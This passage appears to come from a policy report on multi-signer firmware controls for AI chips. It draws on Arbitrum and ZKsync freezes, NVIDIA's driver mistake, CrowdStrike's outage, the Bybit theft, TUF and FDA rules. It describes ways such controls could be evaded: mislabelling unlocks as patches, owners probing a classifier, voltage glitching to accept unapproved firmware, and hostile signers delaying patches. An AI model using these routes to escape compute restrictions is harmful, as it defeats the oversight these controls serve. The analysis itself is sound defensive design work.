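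By then a US federal court had barred the DAO from moving the money. It issued the order on 1 May at the request of families who hold unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea. Their claims total more than $877 million, Unchained reported, and their lawyers argued that the frozen ether was North Korean property. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* quoted a lawyer who said the DAO could do nothing with the funds until a hearing. The court later allowed the binding vote to proceed while the case continued, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

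The freeze gave the families something they could claim, because it moved the money from the thief's control to that of a known group that had to obey the court. A court order against the thief would probably have had little effect. The Aztec proposal had warned that courts might force council members to stop a network. Here a court prevented a release instead, which added a veto that Arbitrum's thresholds did not include. A national court might similarly forbid one signer of a chip regime from approving an unlock that the other signers wanted.

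The second freeze followed a theft from the exchange Binance. On 30 October, the council used the same method to freeze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). At the prices Basis Desk gave three days later, the total was worth about $31 million.

Binance asked for the money back on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's Taiwanese report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). This included a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary poll, a two-week vote and about 18 days of waiting. Binance promised not to proceed if a court forbade the transfer, and its companies offered to pay the council members' resulting legal costs without limit.

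By early December the vote had 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the 150 million minimum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). If Binance's estimate holds, it will get the money back around 24 December, eight weeks after the freeze. Early replies on the forum supported Binance, so even a release with little opposition can take nearly two months.

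That delay is tolerable on Arbitrum because the freeze affects only the stolen money. If the same procedure governed AI chips, owners might wait eight weeks for the signers to lift a restriction that no one still supported.

### How chips and their signers differ

Blockchain freezes most resemble restrictions on AI chips in the harm that acting too late can cause. A thief can move stolen money out of reach within hours, much as a laboratory can release a dangerous model before anyone restricts its chips.

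But rollup users can usually withdraw their money before an upgrade they dislike takes effect. The critic of the Aztec proposal thought instant upgrades dangerous because they remove this option. The owner of an AI chip can't transfer it to a different set of signers. They could buy other hardware next time, but a data centre full of existing chips would remain under the old rules.

The members of blockchain security councils also have different interests from the states that would sign chip updates. ZKsync's council consists mostly of security firms, which the network pays and whose reputations suffer if it fails. None of them gains much by keeping the network frozen, and token holders can vote to replace them. The states signing chip updates would be rivals, and one that benefited from a competitor's idle data centres might welcome a long freeze. The other signers could not remove that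 state as easily as token holders can replace a security firm. The absence of known abuse by these councils is therefore weak evidence about how governments would use the same thresholds.

ZKsync's 12-hour freeze rule is also simpler to enforce than a similar rule for AI chips would be. A rollup's contracts exist in one place, on a public ledger, so a freeze reaches every user at the same moment and everyone can see it. Ethereum's record of time determines when the freeze expires. AI chips would each need to receive the restriction and have a clock that the owner can't alter.

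### Fees and labels outside the thresholds

Scroll's users lost money because the company that developed the network could raise fees without a council signature. The company could adjust some technical settings with its own keys, including two multipliers that determined part of each transaction's fee. L2BEAT reports that it raised them over six days during an incident involving the cryptocurrency company Ether.fi, and that users paid a lot in excess fees. Scroll's rules made the council responsible for protecting users from this kind of abuse, but nobody had given it the task or the tools to monitor fees.

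The council had checked the updates that reached it. Members often found errors in the instructions, and once found a wrongly assigned permission that the company had to correct. The fee change did not go through this review because Scroll had classed it as daily operations. For chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold for settings that stay within a fixed range. This approach would have limited the fee increase, but the designers would have had to recognise in advance that a fee multiplier could do harm. L2BEAT recommends putting each setting either fully under the council's control, with proper monitoring, or explicitly outside it.

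Scroll's nine-signature threshold protected users only as long as its developers chose to keep it. The developers later removed the council by their own decision, after the standard seven-day delay. L2BEAT thought this change should have required a token-holder vote and at least 30 days' notice.

In August 2026 the ZKsync Security Council's *[GAP-5] Update Emergency Upgrade Terminology and Classification* (2026) proposed calling ZKsync's fast upgrades "instant upgrades" and dividing them into two categories, without changing their thresholds. A "security patch" fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, while an "emergency response" deals with an attack or failure already under way. The council wanted to reassure users and banks that a fast upgrade doesn't always mean an attack. It also expected more patches, because AI now helps researchers find flaws sooner.

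The ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) classified all five of the year's fast upgrades as security patches. The council said that there was no sign of an attack when it approved them, and that publishing more technical details would create a security risk. Outsiders therefore have to trust the council's classification. On ZKsync, a wrong label can mislead the public but can't make an upgrade easier to pass, because both categories need the same signatures from the same three bodies. If security patches for AI chips needed fewer signatures than other updates, the signers who chose the label would also be choosing how many signatures were required.

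## Three updates that were not what their labels said

An update's label can be wrong by mistake or through deception. In 2021 NVIDIA mistakenly removed a limit on one of its graphics cards in a driver it had released for another purpose. In 2024 a file that the security company CrowdStrike classed as data crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2025 three executives at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit were deceived into approving what looked like a routine transfer, which gave thieves control of about $1.5 billion. If the number of signatures depends on an update's class, someone has to know what the update will do, and in all three cases the people who gave approval did not know.

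### The driver that lifted NVIDIA's mining limit

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by doing large amounts of computation for a network, were buying many graphics cards meant for video games. To leave more cards for gamers, NVIDIA halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 could mine ether, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The limit was in place when the card went on sale. It restricted one use of a chip the buyer would own, as rules for AI chips would, and left all other uses at full speed.

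The limit depended on the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the software through which Windows controls the card). NVIDIA said a "secure handshake" between the three would stop owners from removing the limit. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, NVIDIA also said that returning to an older driver would not restore full mining speed.

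The next month NVIDIA released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers. Its features included support for NVIDIA's programming tools in a Linux system running inside Windows, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Two German technology sites tried the driver and found the mining limit gone. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* reported that owners didn't need to modify the driver. NVIDIA confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limit in some configurations. The company then withdrew the driver.

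NVIDIA alone had approved the release. Its label as a driver for developers was accurate, but the update also unlocked the card. If the card had had nine signers, with six signatures needed to unlock it and fewer for routine releases, they would have treated the driver as routine because nobody knew that it loosened anything. Requiring six signatures for every release would have involved more people, but they would also have approved the driver if they had read only the list of new features.

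The signers could have caught the mistake by running a mining program on the card before and after installing the driver and comparing the speeds. No set of tests can prove that an update leaves every restriction intact, but the signers can check the restrictions they know about. They could test every proposed update, whatever its label, against a set of forbidden workloads and require the unlocking threshold if any of them runs. They would need to test several kinds of machine, since NVIDIA's driver removed the limit only in some configurations.

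The card's design also made the mistake possible. NVIDIA had stressed that the limit did not depend on the driver alone, yet a new driver was enough to remove it. AnandTech concluded that software protection is only as strong as its weakest link. For AI chips, a safer design would keep the rules in a part of the firmware that routine releases can't change. The manufacturer could also sign internal test versions with a separate key that customers' chips don't accept, so that a test version published by mistake would fail their signature check.

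By the time the driver was withdrawn, copies were already available from many other websites, HotHardware reported, and PC Invasion pointed out that owners who wanted to mine could save the file and never update again. Rollback protection can't stop an owner who never updates, but an expiry date would help. If the driver had stopped working after three months, as rulesets do in the FlexHEG treaty report's example, the unlocked cards would then have needed a corrected version. But on an AI chip, three months might be long enough to train a dangerous model.

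### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two classes of update. Sensor content includes code and arrives with new versions of the sensor, which go through CrowdStrike's tests and Microsoft's certification programme. Rapid response content arrives from the cloud between versions, so that CrowdStrike can quickly start looking for new kinds of attack. The company classes it as configuration data, not code.

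Rapid response content reached customers' machines with less testing. CrowdStrike relied on an automatic checker, the Content Validator, to approve each file instead of trying the files on a few machines first, according to The Stack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released a new file "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). The file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques.

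One rule in the July file made the sensor examine the twenty-first item in a list of only twenty, so the sensor read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The mismatch had been in the sensor's code since February, but earlier files and the test files accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the sensor hadn't needed to read it. The validator passed the July file because it was also written for 21 items. Microsoft's certification couldn't have caught the problem either, because it tested each sensor with the content files that existed at the time.

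The dangerous period lasted 78 minutes. Any Windows computer with a recent version of the sensor crashed if it was online and received the file before 05:27 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, 2024). Microsoft put the total at 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024). That was under 1% of Windows machines, but the crashes halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, TechTarget reported. It took ten days to get about 99% of the Windows sensors back online.

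CrowdStrike correctly labeled its file as data, but wrongly assumed that data was safe enough to send everywhere at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold for changing AI chip parameters within a fixed range, which carries a similar risk. CrowdStrike's validator also checked that files matched a permitted format, but its definition of that format differed from the sensor's by one item. A similar error on AI chips could let five signers stop every chip while believing they were adjusting a setting.

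Extra signatures would have helped little. If nine signers had each consulted the same validator, all nine would have received the same wrong answer. Separate thresholds for restricting and unlocking would not have helped either, since nobody had proposed a restriction, but they would have affected the repair. Because a crashed chip runs nothing, the repair counts as an unlocking update and needs six signatures if signers go by what chips actually do, but it counts as a patch if they go by the rules. A regime would have to settle this in advance, or a few signers could insist on the stricter reading while everyone's chips remained crashed.

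### Staged release and control by owners

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release content files in stages. A new file now goes first to a small group of machines and then to successively larger groups. The company waits between stages to check for problems, and withdraws the file if it finds any. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, only about 85,000 machines would have crashed. The fault would probably have been easy to notice, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a common type of message.

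The company also changed the sensor to check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every new file with the software that would interpret it. It hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code. It also let customers choose where and when to install content updates, and gave them release notes describing the changes.

Staged release would suit security patches for AI chips, because a flaw that stops chips shows up in the first group. It protects much less against a dangerous unlock, because the first chips to receive one would run normally, and a laboratory that owned them could train the model that the old rules had prevented. For an unlock, a delay before the first stage helps more than delays between stages.

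The first state to receive a restriction would be at a disadvantage until its rivals received it too. To avoid this, each state could place the same share of its chips in every stage. The signers would also have to decide who may halt a release between stages. If one official can do so, that official can veto restrictions that four or more signers have approved. But if halting takes six signatures, a faulty restriction could spread to every chip before enough signers respond. The rules could let a few signers halt a release for a day and require more signatures for a longer halt, much as ZKsync does with its freezes.

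A staged rollout must also allow a return to the old firmware, which rollback protection can block. Chips should therefore raise the minimum version they accept only after the last stage, although this means the old version stays usable for longer, along with any flaws the patch was meant to fix.

Letting owners choose when to install an update would be harder to copy for AI chips. CrowdStrike's customers want its protection, so most of them will probably install an update once it seems safe. The owner of an AI chip may want to avoid a restriction, and if owners could postpone restrictions indefinitely, the result would be the ratchet towards permissiveness that the treaty report describes. With a fixed grace period of perhaps a week, a hospital could wait to see whether the update crashed other people's chips, but a laboratory could not put off the restriction forever. Even a week could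 be too long in an emergency.

### Three valid signatures at Bybit

Bybit stored much of its ether in a cold wallet, which keeps cryptocurrency disconnected from the internet. Payments from the wallet needed three signatures. On 21 February 2025 the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives signed what appeared to be a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. Half an hour later the finance chief called Zhou to say all the ether was gone.

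The request they had signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet instead of making the transfer, and the thieves used the new code to empty the wallet. Bybit (2025) announced that day that the attack had altered the wallet's logic and disguised the screen the signers used. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

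The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to collect signatures, and altered the web page on which the executives reviewed requests. They had not stolen any of the signers' keys. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Zhou, who signed last, said everyone had seen the same page with the correct address. Outside security researchers found no flaw in the wallet's code, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025). Three authorised people had signed, and the wallet carried out what they had signed, as it was designed to.

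Each executive could have checked the request on a separate device. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Fierman of the research firm Chainalysis said that they approved it without verifying the full details on those devices. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers trusted the web page too much, but they also show that the devices would have been little help to most people, because both the real request and the false one appeared largely as long strings of characters. One field did show that the false request was of an unusual and more powerful type, but Bybit had approved a legitimate request of that type on 14 January.

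The wallet required three signatures for every request, whether it moved a little money or replaced the wallet's code. Suppose it had required three for a transfer and five for a code change, and had classified each request itself. It would have rejected this request, which had only three signatures, and the failure of what looked like a routine transfer would have warned the executives that something was wrong. The higher threshold would not have stopped thieves who knew about it, because they could have shown the same false page to five people. And if the wallet had relied on the web page to classify the request, the request would have passed as a transfer.

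A mandatory delay for code changes might have helped more. With a 24-hour delay, like the one for upgrades approved by ZKsync's token holders, Bybit's staff could have examined the change with other software before it took effect. They would probably have noticed within hours that the expected transfer had not arrived.

Rivas and colleagues would go further and use a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, so that no number of signatures could change its code, much like the permanent bottom layer of firmware proposed for FlexHEG. They also suggest checking signed requests automatically against fixed rules before they take effect. The wallet itself would have to enforce this check, because Bybit's wallet accepted valid signatures no matter who submitted them, and the thieves submitted them themselves.

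Bybit (2025) later said that it had moved most of its remaining funds out of wallets managed with Safe's software on the day of the theft. Safe rebuilt its systems, replaced its passwords and keys, and brought the service back in phases. It also promised to lead an industry-wide effort to make requests easier to verify.

### Signing requests that people can read

Ethereum already had a standard, EIP-712, that let wallets display a request as labelled fields, such as an amount and a recipient. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls it a step forward but not enough. In the Bybit case, the important instruction was inside another one, and EIP-712 could not put the inner instruction into plain language.

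In May 2026 a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a fuller system. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, states the system's aim as "What You See Is What You Sign" and lists the Bybit theft among the losses that signing unreadable requests has helped cause. The wallet maker Ledger started the work, and the draft of the underlying format, ERC-7730, dates from a year before the theft.

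Under this format, someone who knows an application writes a small file, called a descriptor, that wallets use to turn the application's instructions into sentences. A descriptor for payments might contain the sentence "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet fills in the amount and the recipient from the request the user is about to sign, so an altered web page can't change them. The Ethereum Foundation hosts a public registry of these files, and anyone can keep a copy, according to Sourcify, a contributor.

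Signers then depend on the descriptor. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), which is still a draft, warns that attackers could use descriptors to make unsafe requests look harmless. An attacker might put a misleading file in a registry or give a worthless token the name of a well-known one. Wallets must therefore check that a descriptor belongs to the program in question and warn users about names they can't verify. The draft recommends that registries keep a public record of every change and require several parties to approve entries.

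A companion draft, *ERC-8176*, lets auditors and wallet makers sign a descriptor to vouch for it. Each wallet has its own rules for whose signatures count and how many it needs, so approving a description requires a signing threshold too. For AI chips, that threshold would have to be at least as high as the one for unlocking. Otherwise a small group could describe a large unlock as a minor patch, and the other signers could approve it in good faith.

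One participant in the public discussion of the companion draft objected that a review is valid only at the time it is made. If the program later changes, an accurate description can become false. CrowdStrike's tests failed in a similar way because they covered only the content files that existed at the time. Signers in a chip regime would need to review their descriptions again whenever the firmware changed.

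Other work aims to protect the web page itself. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation gave the Freedom of the Press Foundation a grant to develop a tool that checks whether a page's code matches the version its developers published, and blocks the page if it doesn't (Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* (2026)). This would catch tampering on the server or on the way to the user. It might not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the thieves controlled a developer's computer. If they could also have used the key that marks a page as genuine, the altered page would have passed the check.

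Payments are fairly easy to describe because they have few parts. A parameter file for AI chips could be just as easy to describe, in a sentence such as "Lower the limit on training runs from 10^26 to 10^25 operations". New firmware has no such summary, so a signer who wants to know what it does must examine the source code, build the firmware from it and confirm that the result matches the file awaiting signature.

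### When all the signers rely on one description

A simple calculation shows how little extra signatures add when the signers share a source of information. Suppose someone proposes a harmful update, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has falsified the description that every signer reads. If that happens, they all sign. If not, each signer has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger. The chance that k signers all approve the update is then

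1% + 99% × (10%)^k.

| Signatures needed | Chance of approval if nobody can falsify the description | Chance of approval with the 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 1.0% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 1.0% |

Raising the number of signatures from three to nine barely reduces the risk. Having one of the original three signers check the update with separate software helps much more. Even if that signer also misses 10% of dangers, the chance of approval falls from 1.1% to 0.2%.

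This works only if every group large enough to approve an update includes a signer who checks it separately. A false description can make all the signers who rely on it approve or refuse whatever the attacker wants, so a cautious design would treat them as hostile signers controlled by one person. If there are nine signers, and it takes four to restrict and six to unlock, at most three can safely depend on the same software. If four did, an attacker who altered it could trick them into imposing a restriction and then into refusing to lift it.

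Nine signers would therefore need at least three independently built systems for reading and testing updates. Few states could build one for AI chips, and the rest would probably borrow an ally's. The borrowing states' signatures would count towards the threshold, but those states would miss whatever the ally's system missed.

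## Who sorts updates into classes in software signing and medical devices

Two existing systems apply different approval rules to different kinds of software change. The Update Framework (TUF), which protects software downloads from attackers, assigns separate keys to separate jobs, and the receiving computer checks which keys may sign which files. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets the manufacturer decide first whether a change needs approval and can check that decision later.

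### Separate keys for separate jobs

Work on The Update Framework (TUF) began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular systems for installing Linux software. TUF, which publishers can add to their update systems, divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signing threshold. The root role signs a list of the keys and thresholds for every role, including its own. The targets role signs a list of the files that users may install, with the hash of each. The snapshot role signs the version numbers of the current lists, so that an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one. The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest, so that a computer can detect if someone is hiding updates from it.

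Sigstore, a software-signing service, uses TUF to distribute its own keys. Sigstore's *Security model* says that five people from different companies and academic institutions hold the root keys, and its *Threat Model* says that adding a new top-level key takes three of their signatures. A copy of Sigstore's *root-signing* files gives the arrangement for all four TUF roles.

| Role | What it controls | Signatures needed at Sigstore |
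|---|---|---|
| Root | keys and thresholds for every role | 3 of 5 people |
| Targets | which files users should trust | 3 of the same 5 people |
| Snapshot | which versions of the lists belong together | 1 automated key |
| Timestamp | which snapshot is the latest | 1 automated key |

Sigstore lets a program renew the automated signatures, which last two weeks, because neither automated key can add a file to the trusted list. A thief who stole both keys could hide an update for a while but couldn't issue a fake one.

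These thresholds depend on the role, not on the direction of the change. Removing a file from the trusted list takes the same three signatures as adding one. The publisher sets the thresholds and can set them very low. A June status page from Thomson Reuters (2026) shows one required signature for every role, including root.

### Limits on what each key may sign

The targets role can authorize another group of keys, with its own threshold, to sign only certain files. If a team may sign files in a folder called "network", a computer using TUF rejects anything the team signs outside that folder, even if the signatures are valid. The computer applies this check at every step in a chain of delegations, so no group can pass on more authority than it received. Uptane uses the same four roles for software on the control units in vehicles.

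On AI chips, this method could separate routine repairs from changes to the restrictions. Engineers might hold keys for cooling or networking firmware, while only the nine signers could change the file that limits training. Nobody would need to judge whether a cooling update was really a patch, because the chip would block it from replacing the limits.

The separation fails if the cooling firmware can affect the limits once it is running. TUF checks a file's name, size and hash, but not what the file does. Firmware that can write to the memory that holds the limits could change them without replacing the protected file. NVIDIA's mining limit had a similar weakness, since a new driver was enough to remove it. A chip would therefore need hardware barriers that match the divisions between its files.

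The need for speed can also weaken the separation. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding TUF to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. At least two people would sign for root. Two other keys would sign the main list, and administrators would then destroy them to prevent theft. But developers expect their uploads to be available immediately, so one automated key would approve the packages. Anyone who broke into PyPI could use that key to approve malicious software. The TUF specification forbids automated keys in any role that users ultimately trust for the files they install. If AI chips needed weekly patches, their signers would face the same pressure to let a program approve the patches.

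### Changing the keys and thresholds

A new root list must meet the signature thresholds of both the old list and the new one. Suppose a chip regime that requires six of nine root signatures plans to add three members and raise the requirement to eight of twelve. At least eight of the twelve must sign, including at least six of the original nine. The existing members therefore control who joins. The new list also can't take effect unless enough of its members have working keys, so a mistake in the list is less likely to lock everyone out. A computer that has missed several root lists checks each one in order, which would let a chip catch up after a year offline.

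The root signers can change every other rule. On a chip, they could give the engineers' keys authority over the training limits, or lower the unlocking threshold to one signature. At Sigstore, an attacker who took control of the root could take over every other part of the service, and the administrators couldn't recover without regaining control of the root. This is another reason for a chip's root threshold to be at least as high as its unlocking threshold.

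When a TUF root list expires, the computer stops accepting updates and reports a possible attack, but TUF does not shut down installed software. If AI chips worked the same way, signers who missed a deadline would delay repairs but would not stop anyone's chips.

### The manufacturer decides first

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which the agency still lists as final, gives the procedure for deciding whether a software change needs one.

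A medical device manufacturer assesses the risks of a software change and decides whether the change needs FDA clearance. If not, it tests the new software and reconsiders if the results are unexpected. It then records its reasons and can release the change without asking FDA. Investigators can demand those records later, and a manufacturer that wrongly decides against clearance and sells the changed device breaks the law and risks enforcement.

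The FDA treats an update as a design change even if the manufacturer calls it a "patch", "bug fix" or "tweak". A change needs clearance whether it could make the device significantly safer or significantly more dangerous.

Device manufacturers must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, so several small changes can together require clearance. A similar rule for chips would prevent routine updates from adding up to a large loosening without further approval. Suppose any increase of up to 5% in the cap on training counts as routine. If the chip compared each new cap with the previous one, fifteen 5% increases would double it. Comparing each new cap with the one that six signers last approved would mean that the second 5% increase needed six signatures.

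Under FDA's approach to combined changes, a manufacturer assesses the changes both separately and together. It can release those that don't need clearance while it waits for a decision on the rest, as long as the changes work independently. Chip signers could also split mixed updates this way, so that an urgent repair wouldn't have to wait for agreement on an unlock.

The main difficulty is the wording. FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. It first published guidance on these terms in 1997, and two decades later it still advised manufacturers to contact it about "gray areas". States with rival interests would have more reason than device makers to exploit vague words.

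### Security fixes and plans approved in advance

A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity usually needs no new 510(k), provided it has no other effect on the device. The manufacturer must check this by analysis or testing. If it finds another effect, it must answer FDA's other questions, such as whether the change creates a new risk of serious harm or affects how well the device performs its medical function. A security fix that delayed a heart monitor's alarm would therefore raise these questions. Makers of "cyber devices" have already done some of the work, because a 2022 law requires their applications to include cybersecurity information, according to FDA.

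FDA next asks whether a change only returns the device to the specification FDA last cleared. If so, the change probably needs no new clearance. This test would settle two disputes about chips. A repair that stops owners from exceeding a training cap would be a patch, because the specification always included the cap. A repair that restarts crashed chips would also be a patch, even though the chips can do more afterwards.

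The test works only if the specification is clear. When the specification is missing or ambiguous, FDA tells manufacturers to continue to the questions about risk. FDA also warns them to analyse any change that adds a feature that was specified but not yet built. On a chip, an exception that signers approved years ago but never activated could be reintroduced as a "repair" after the reasons for approving it no longer applied.

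FDA can also approve changes in advance. The maker of a device that uses AI can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and their likely effects, as Vecchione reported in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

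The signers of a chip regime could do the same. Six of them might approve a plan that let any four patch the networking firmware, provided each patch passed certain tests and didn't change the training limits. FlexHEG's parameter range is a simple plan of this kind. Because the six would be approving changes they hadn't seen, the plan should have an expiry date.

### What a machine can compare

If a file contains several numerical limits, the chip can compare each one with its old value and require six signatures if any becomes looser. But the designers must also protect the definitions of what each limit counts. If an update makes the chip count only half its operations, a cap of 10^26 effectively becomes 2 × 10^26, even though the number in the file stays the same.

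No comparison of this kind works for all new code. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No classifier can always tell whether new firmware permits anything that the old firmware refused. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program, P, ever finishes. Someone could write new firmware that copies the old rules, except that when an owner asks to run a forbidden workload, it first runs P and allows the workload if P finishes. This firmware permits more than the old version only if P finishes, so classifying it would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

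The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all, but in practice there are far too many. For a single kilobyte of memory, the number of possible states has more than 2,400 digits.

Rice's theorem still allows a proof that a particular update is safe. A proposer could write the firmware in a simple style and attach a mathematical proof that it permits nothing new. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a chip or a signer's computer could check it. Some updates would still arrive without a proof, and the classifier would have to return "don't know" for those.

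### Four possible deciders

Suppose again that nine signers govern the chips, that three of them may be hostile, and that restricting or patching takes four signatures while unlocking takes six. An update's class then determines whether four signatures are enough to approve it.

Letting the chip classify updates removes politics from the decision, because nobody can bribe or threaten a chip. But the chip can apply only the tests its designers thought of. An owner could privately try thousands of updates against those tests to find one that loosens the rules but passes as a patch. The classifier would also need updates, and these should require six signatures. Otherwise four signers could rewrite it to put any update in whichever class they wanted.

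The proposer could choose the class, as manufacturers do under FDA rules, and other signers could challenge it. This is fast, and the proposer usually knows the update best. But nobody has the legal power over major states that the FDA has over manufacturers. Punishment would also come too late if a laboratory had already used a mislabelled update to train a dangerous model. Signers would therefore have to challenge the class before the update took effect, perhaps within 48 hours.

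A right to challenge labels can itself be abused. If one objection raises a patch's requirement to six signatures, a state that benefits from a flaw can object to every repair. Requiring four signers for an objection prevents three hostile signers from obstructing repairs this way, but makes false labels more likely to survive. Suppose each of the six honest signers independently has a 70% chance of spotting a false label. At least one will spot it 99.9% of the time, but at least four will spot it only 74% of the time.

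An independent body, such as an international laboratory, could examine the source code and test whether updated chips ran forbidden workloads. Petrie and Aarne allow for this in FlexHEG, where an update's approval could depend on other conditions as well as signatures. The laboratory would have more expertise than most signers, but the states that funded it or appointed its staff might influence its findings. If a certified patch needed only two signatures, two hostile signers who controlled the laboratory could unlock every chip, whereas if it needed four, three hostile signers would still have to deceive an honest one. A laboratory under hostile control might also refuse to certify genuine repairs, so signers should be able to approve an uncertified patch with six signatures.

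The signers could also vote on an update's class, but this adds very little. If five votes could classify an unlock as a patch, five signers could unlock the chips despite the six-signature rule. Moving an update into a class that needs fewer signatures must therefore take six votes, but six signers can already approve the update as an unlock. A vote is useful mainly for future updates, as when six signers approve a plan that four can later carry out.

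The safest combination is probably to let the chip classify changes to numbers and updates that come with a proof, and to let the laboratory certify patches that fall within an approved plan. Any other update would need six signatures.

### When doubtful updates need the most signatures

FDA has a similar rule for when manufacturers can't estimate how likely a software fault is to cause harm. It tells them to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. Manufacturers often can't make that estimate because software faults don't occur at random the way failures from worn parts do.

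Sending every doubtful chip update to the strictest class ensures that nobody can gain from making an unlock hard to recognise, but it also makes genuine repairs harder to approve. Suppose each willing signer has a 90% chance of being ready to sign a patch within a day. The table shows how often the patch gets enough signatures in that time.

| Signatures needed | All nine are willing | Three refuse |
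|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 6 | 99% | 53% |

The higher threshold adds almost no delay when every signer cooperates. If three signers refuse, it delays nearly half of all patches beyond the first day, because all six remaining signers must be ready.

Some new restrictions could also need six signatures, even though the regime was meant to let four signers respond to a new danger. For example, the signers might want to block a training method that nobody had foreseen, and the code to detect it would probably be too complicated to come with a proof. The designers could reduce this problem by giving each major function of the chip an off switch in the parameter file. The chip could verify that turning a function off permits nothing new, so four signatures would be enough. The switches would be cruder than new code because they would also stop harmless uses of the function.

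### Patching too slowly or too quickly

A firmware bug can unlock a chip without any signatures, letting owners who know about it exceed the training cap until a patch arrives. If the patch needs six signatures, a threshold meant to prevent unlocking, four signers can keep the chips unlocked by refusing to approve it.

Reviewing the patch is also risky, because the patch shows where the flaw is. In November 2026 Google reported that attackers were using AI to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they fix (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press, 2026). In a chip regime, nine governments would see each patch before any chip received it. A hostile government could delay its signature while its own laboratories used the flaw.

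According to the same report, a rush to patch PHP, a programming language that many websites use, caused some limited outages and delays. AI had helped find widespread flaws in the language, which led to urgent calls to install updates. On 17 November a classified network at the US National Security Agency went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after the PHP patching. The agency said only that the failure happened during scheduled routine maintenance.

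More time doesn't always prevent such failures. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on 11 November, and the company traced part of the problem to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. Months of gradual installation had not revealed the defect. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. These cases don't show how often rushed patches fail, but they do show that both hurried and gradual repairs can stop important systems.

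Faster discovery of flaws will make the choice harder. Cappos, whose research led to TUF, told the reporters that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If that continues, signers will face more urgent flaws without getting reliable patches any sooner.

Four signers could instead use the off switches to disable the vulnerable function immediately, for at most two weeks, while everyone examined the permanent repair. This would avoid rushing new code onto every chip, but the signers would need a limit on repeated use, like the one ZKsync placed on its freezes. If the flaw were in a function that every workload needs, turning it off would stop the chips.

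Some flaws would also let an owner bypass the switch. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which an owner disturbs a chip's voltage as it checks a signature, which can make the chip accept unapproved firmware. That owner could then ignore both the switch and the patch.

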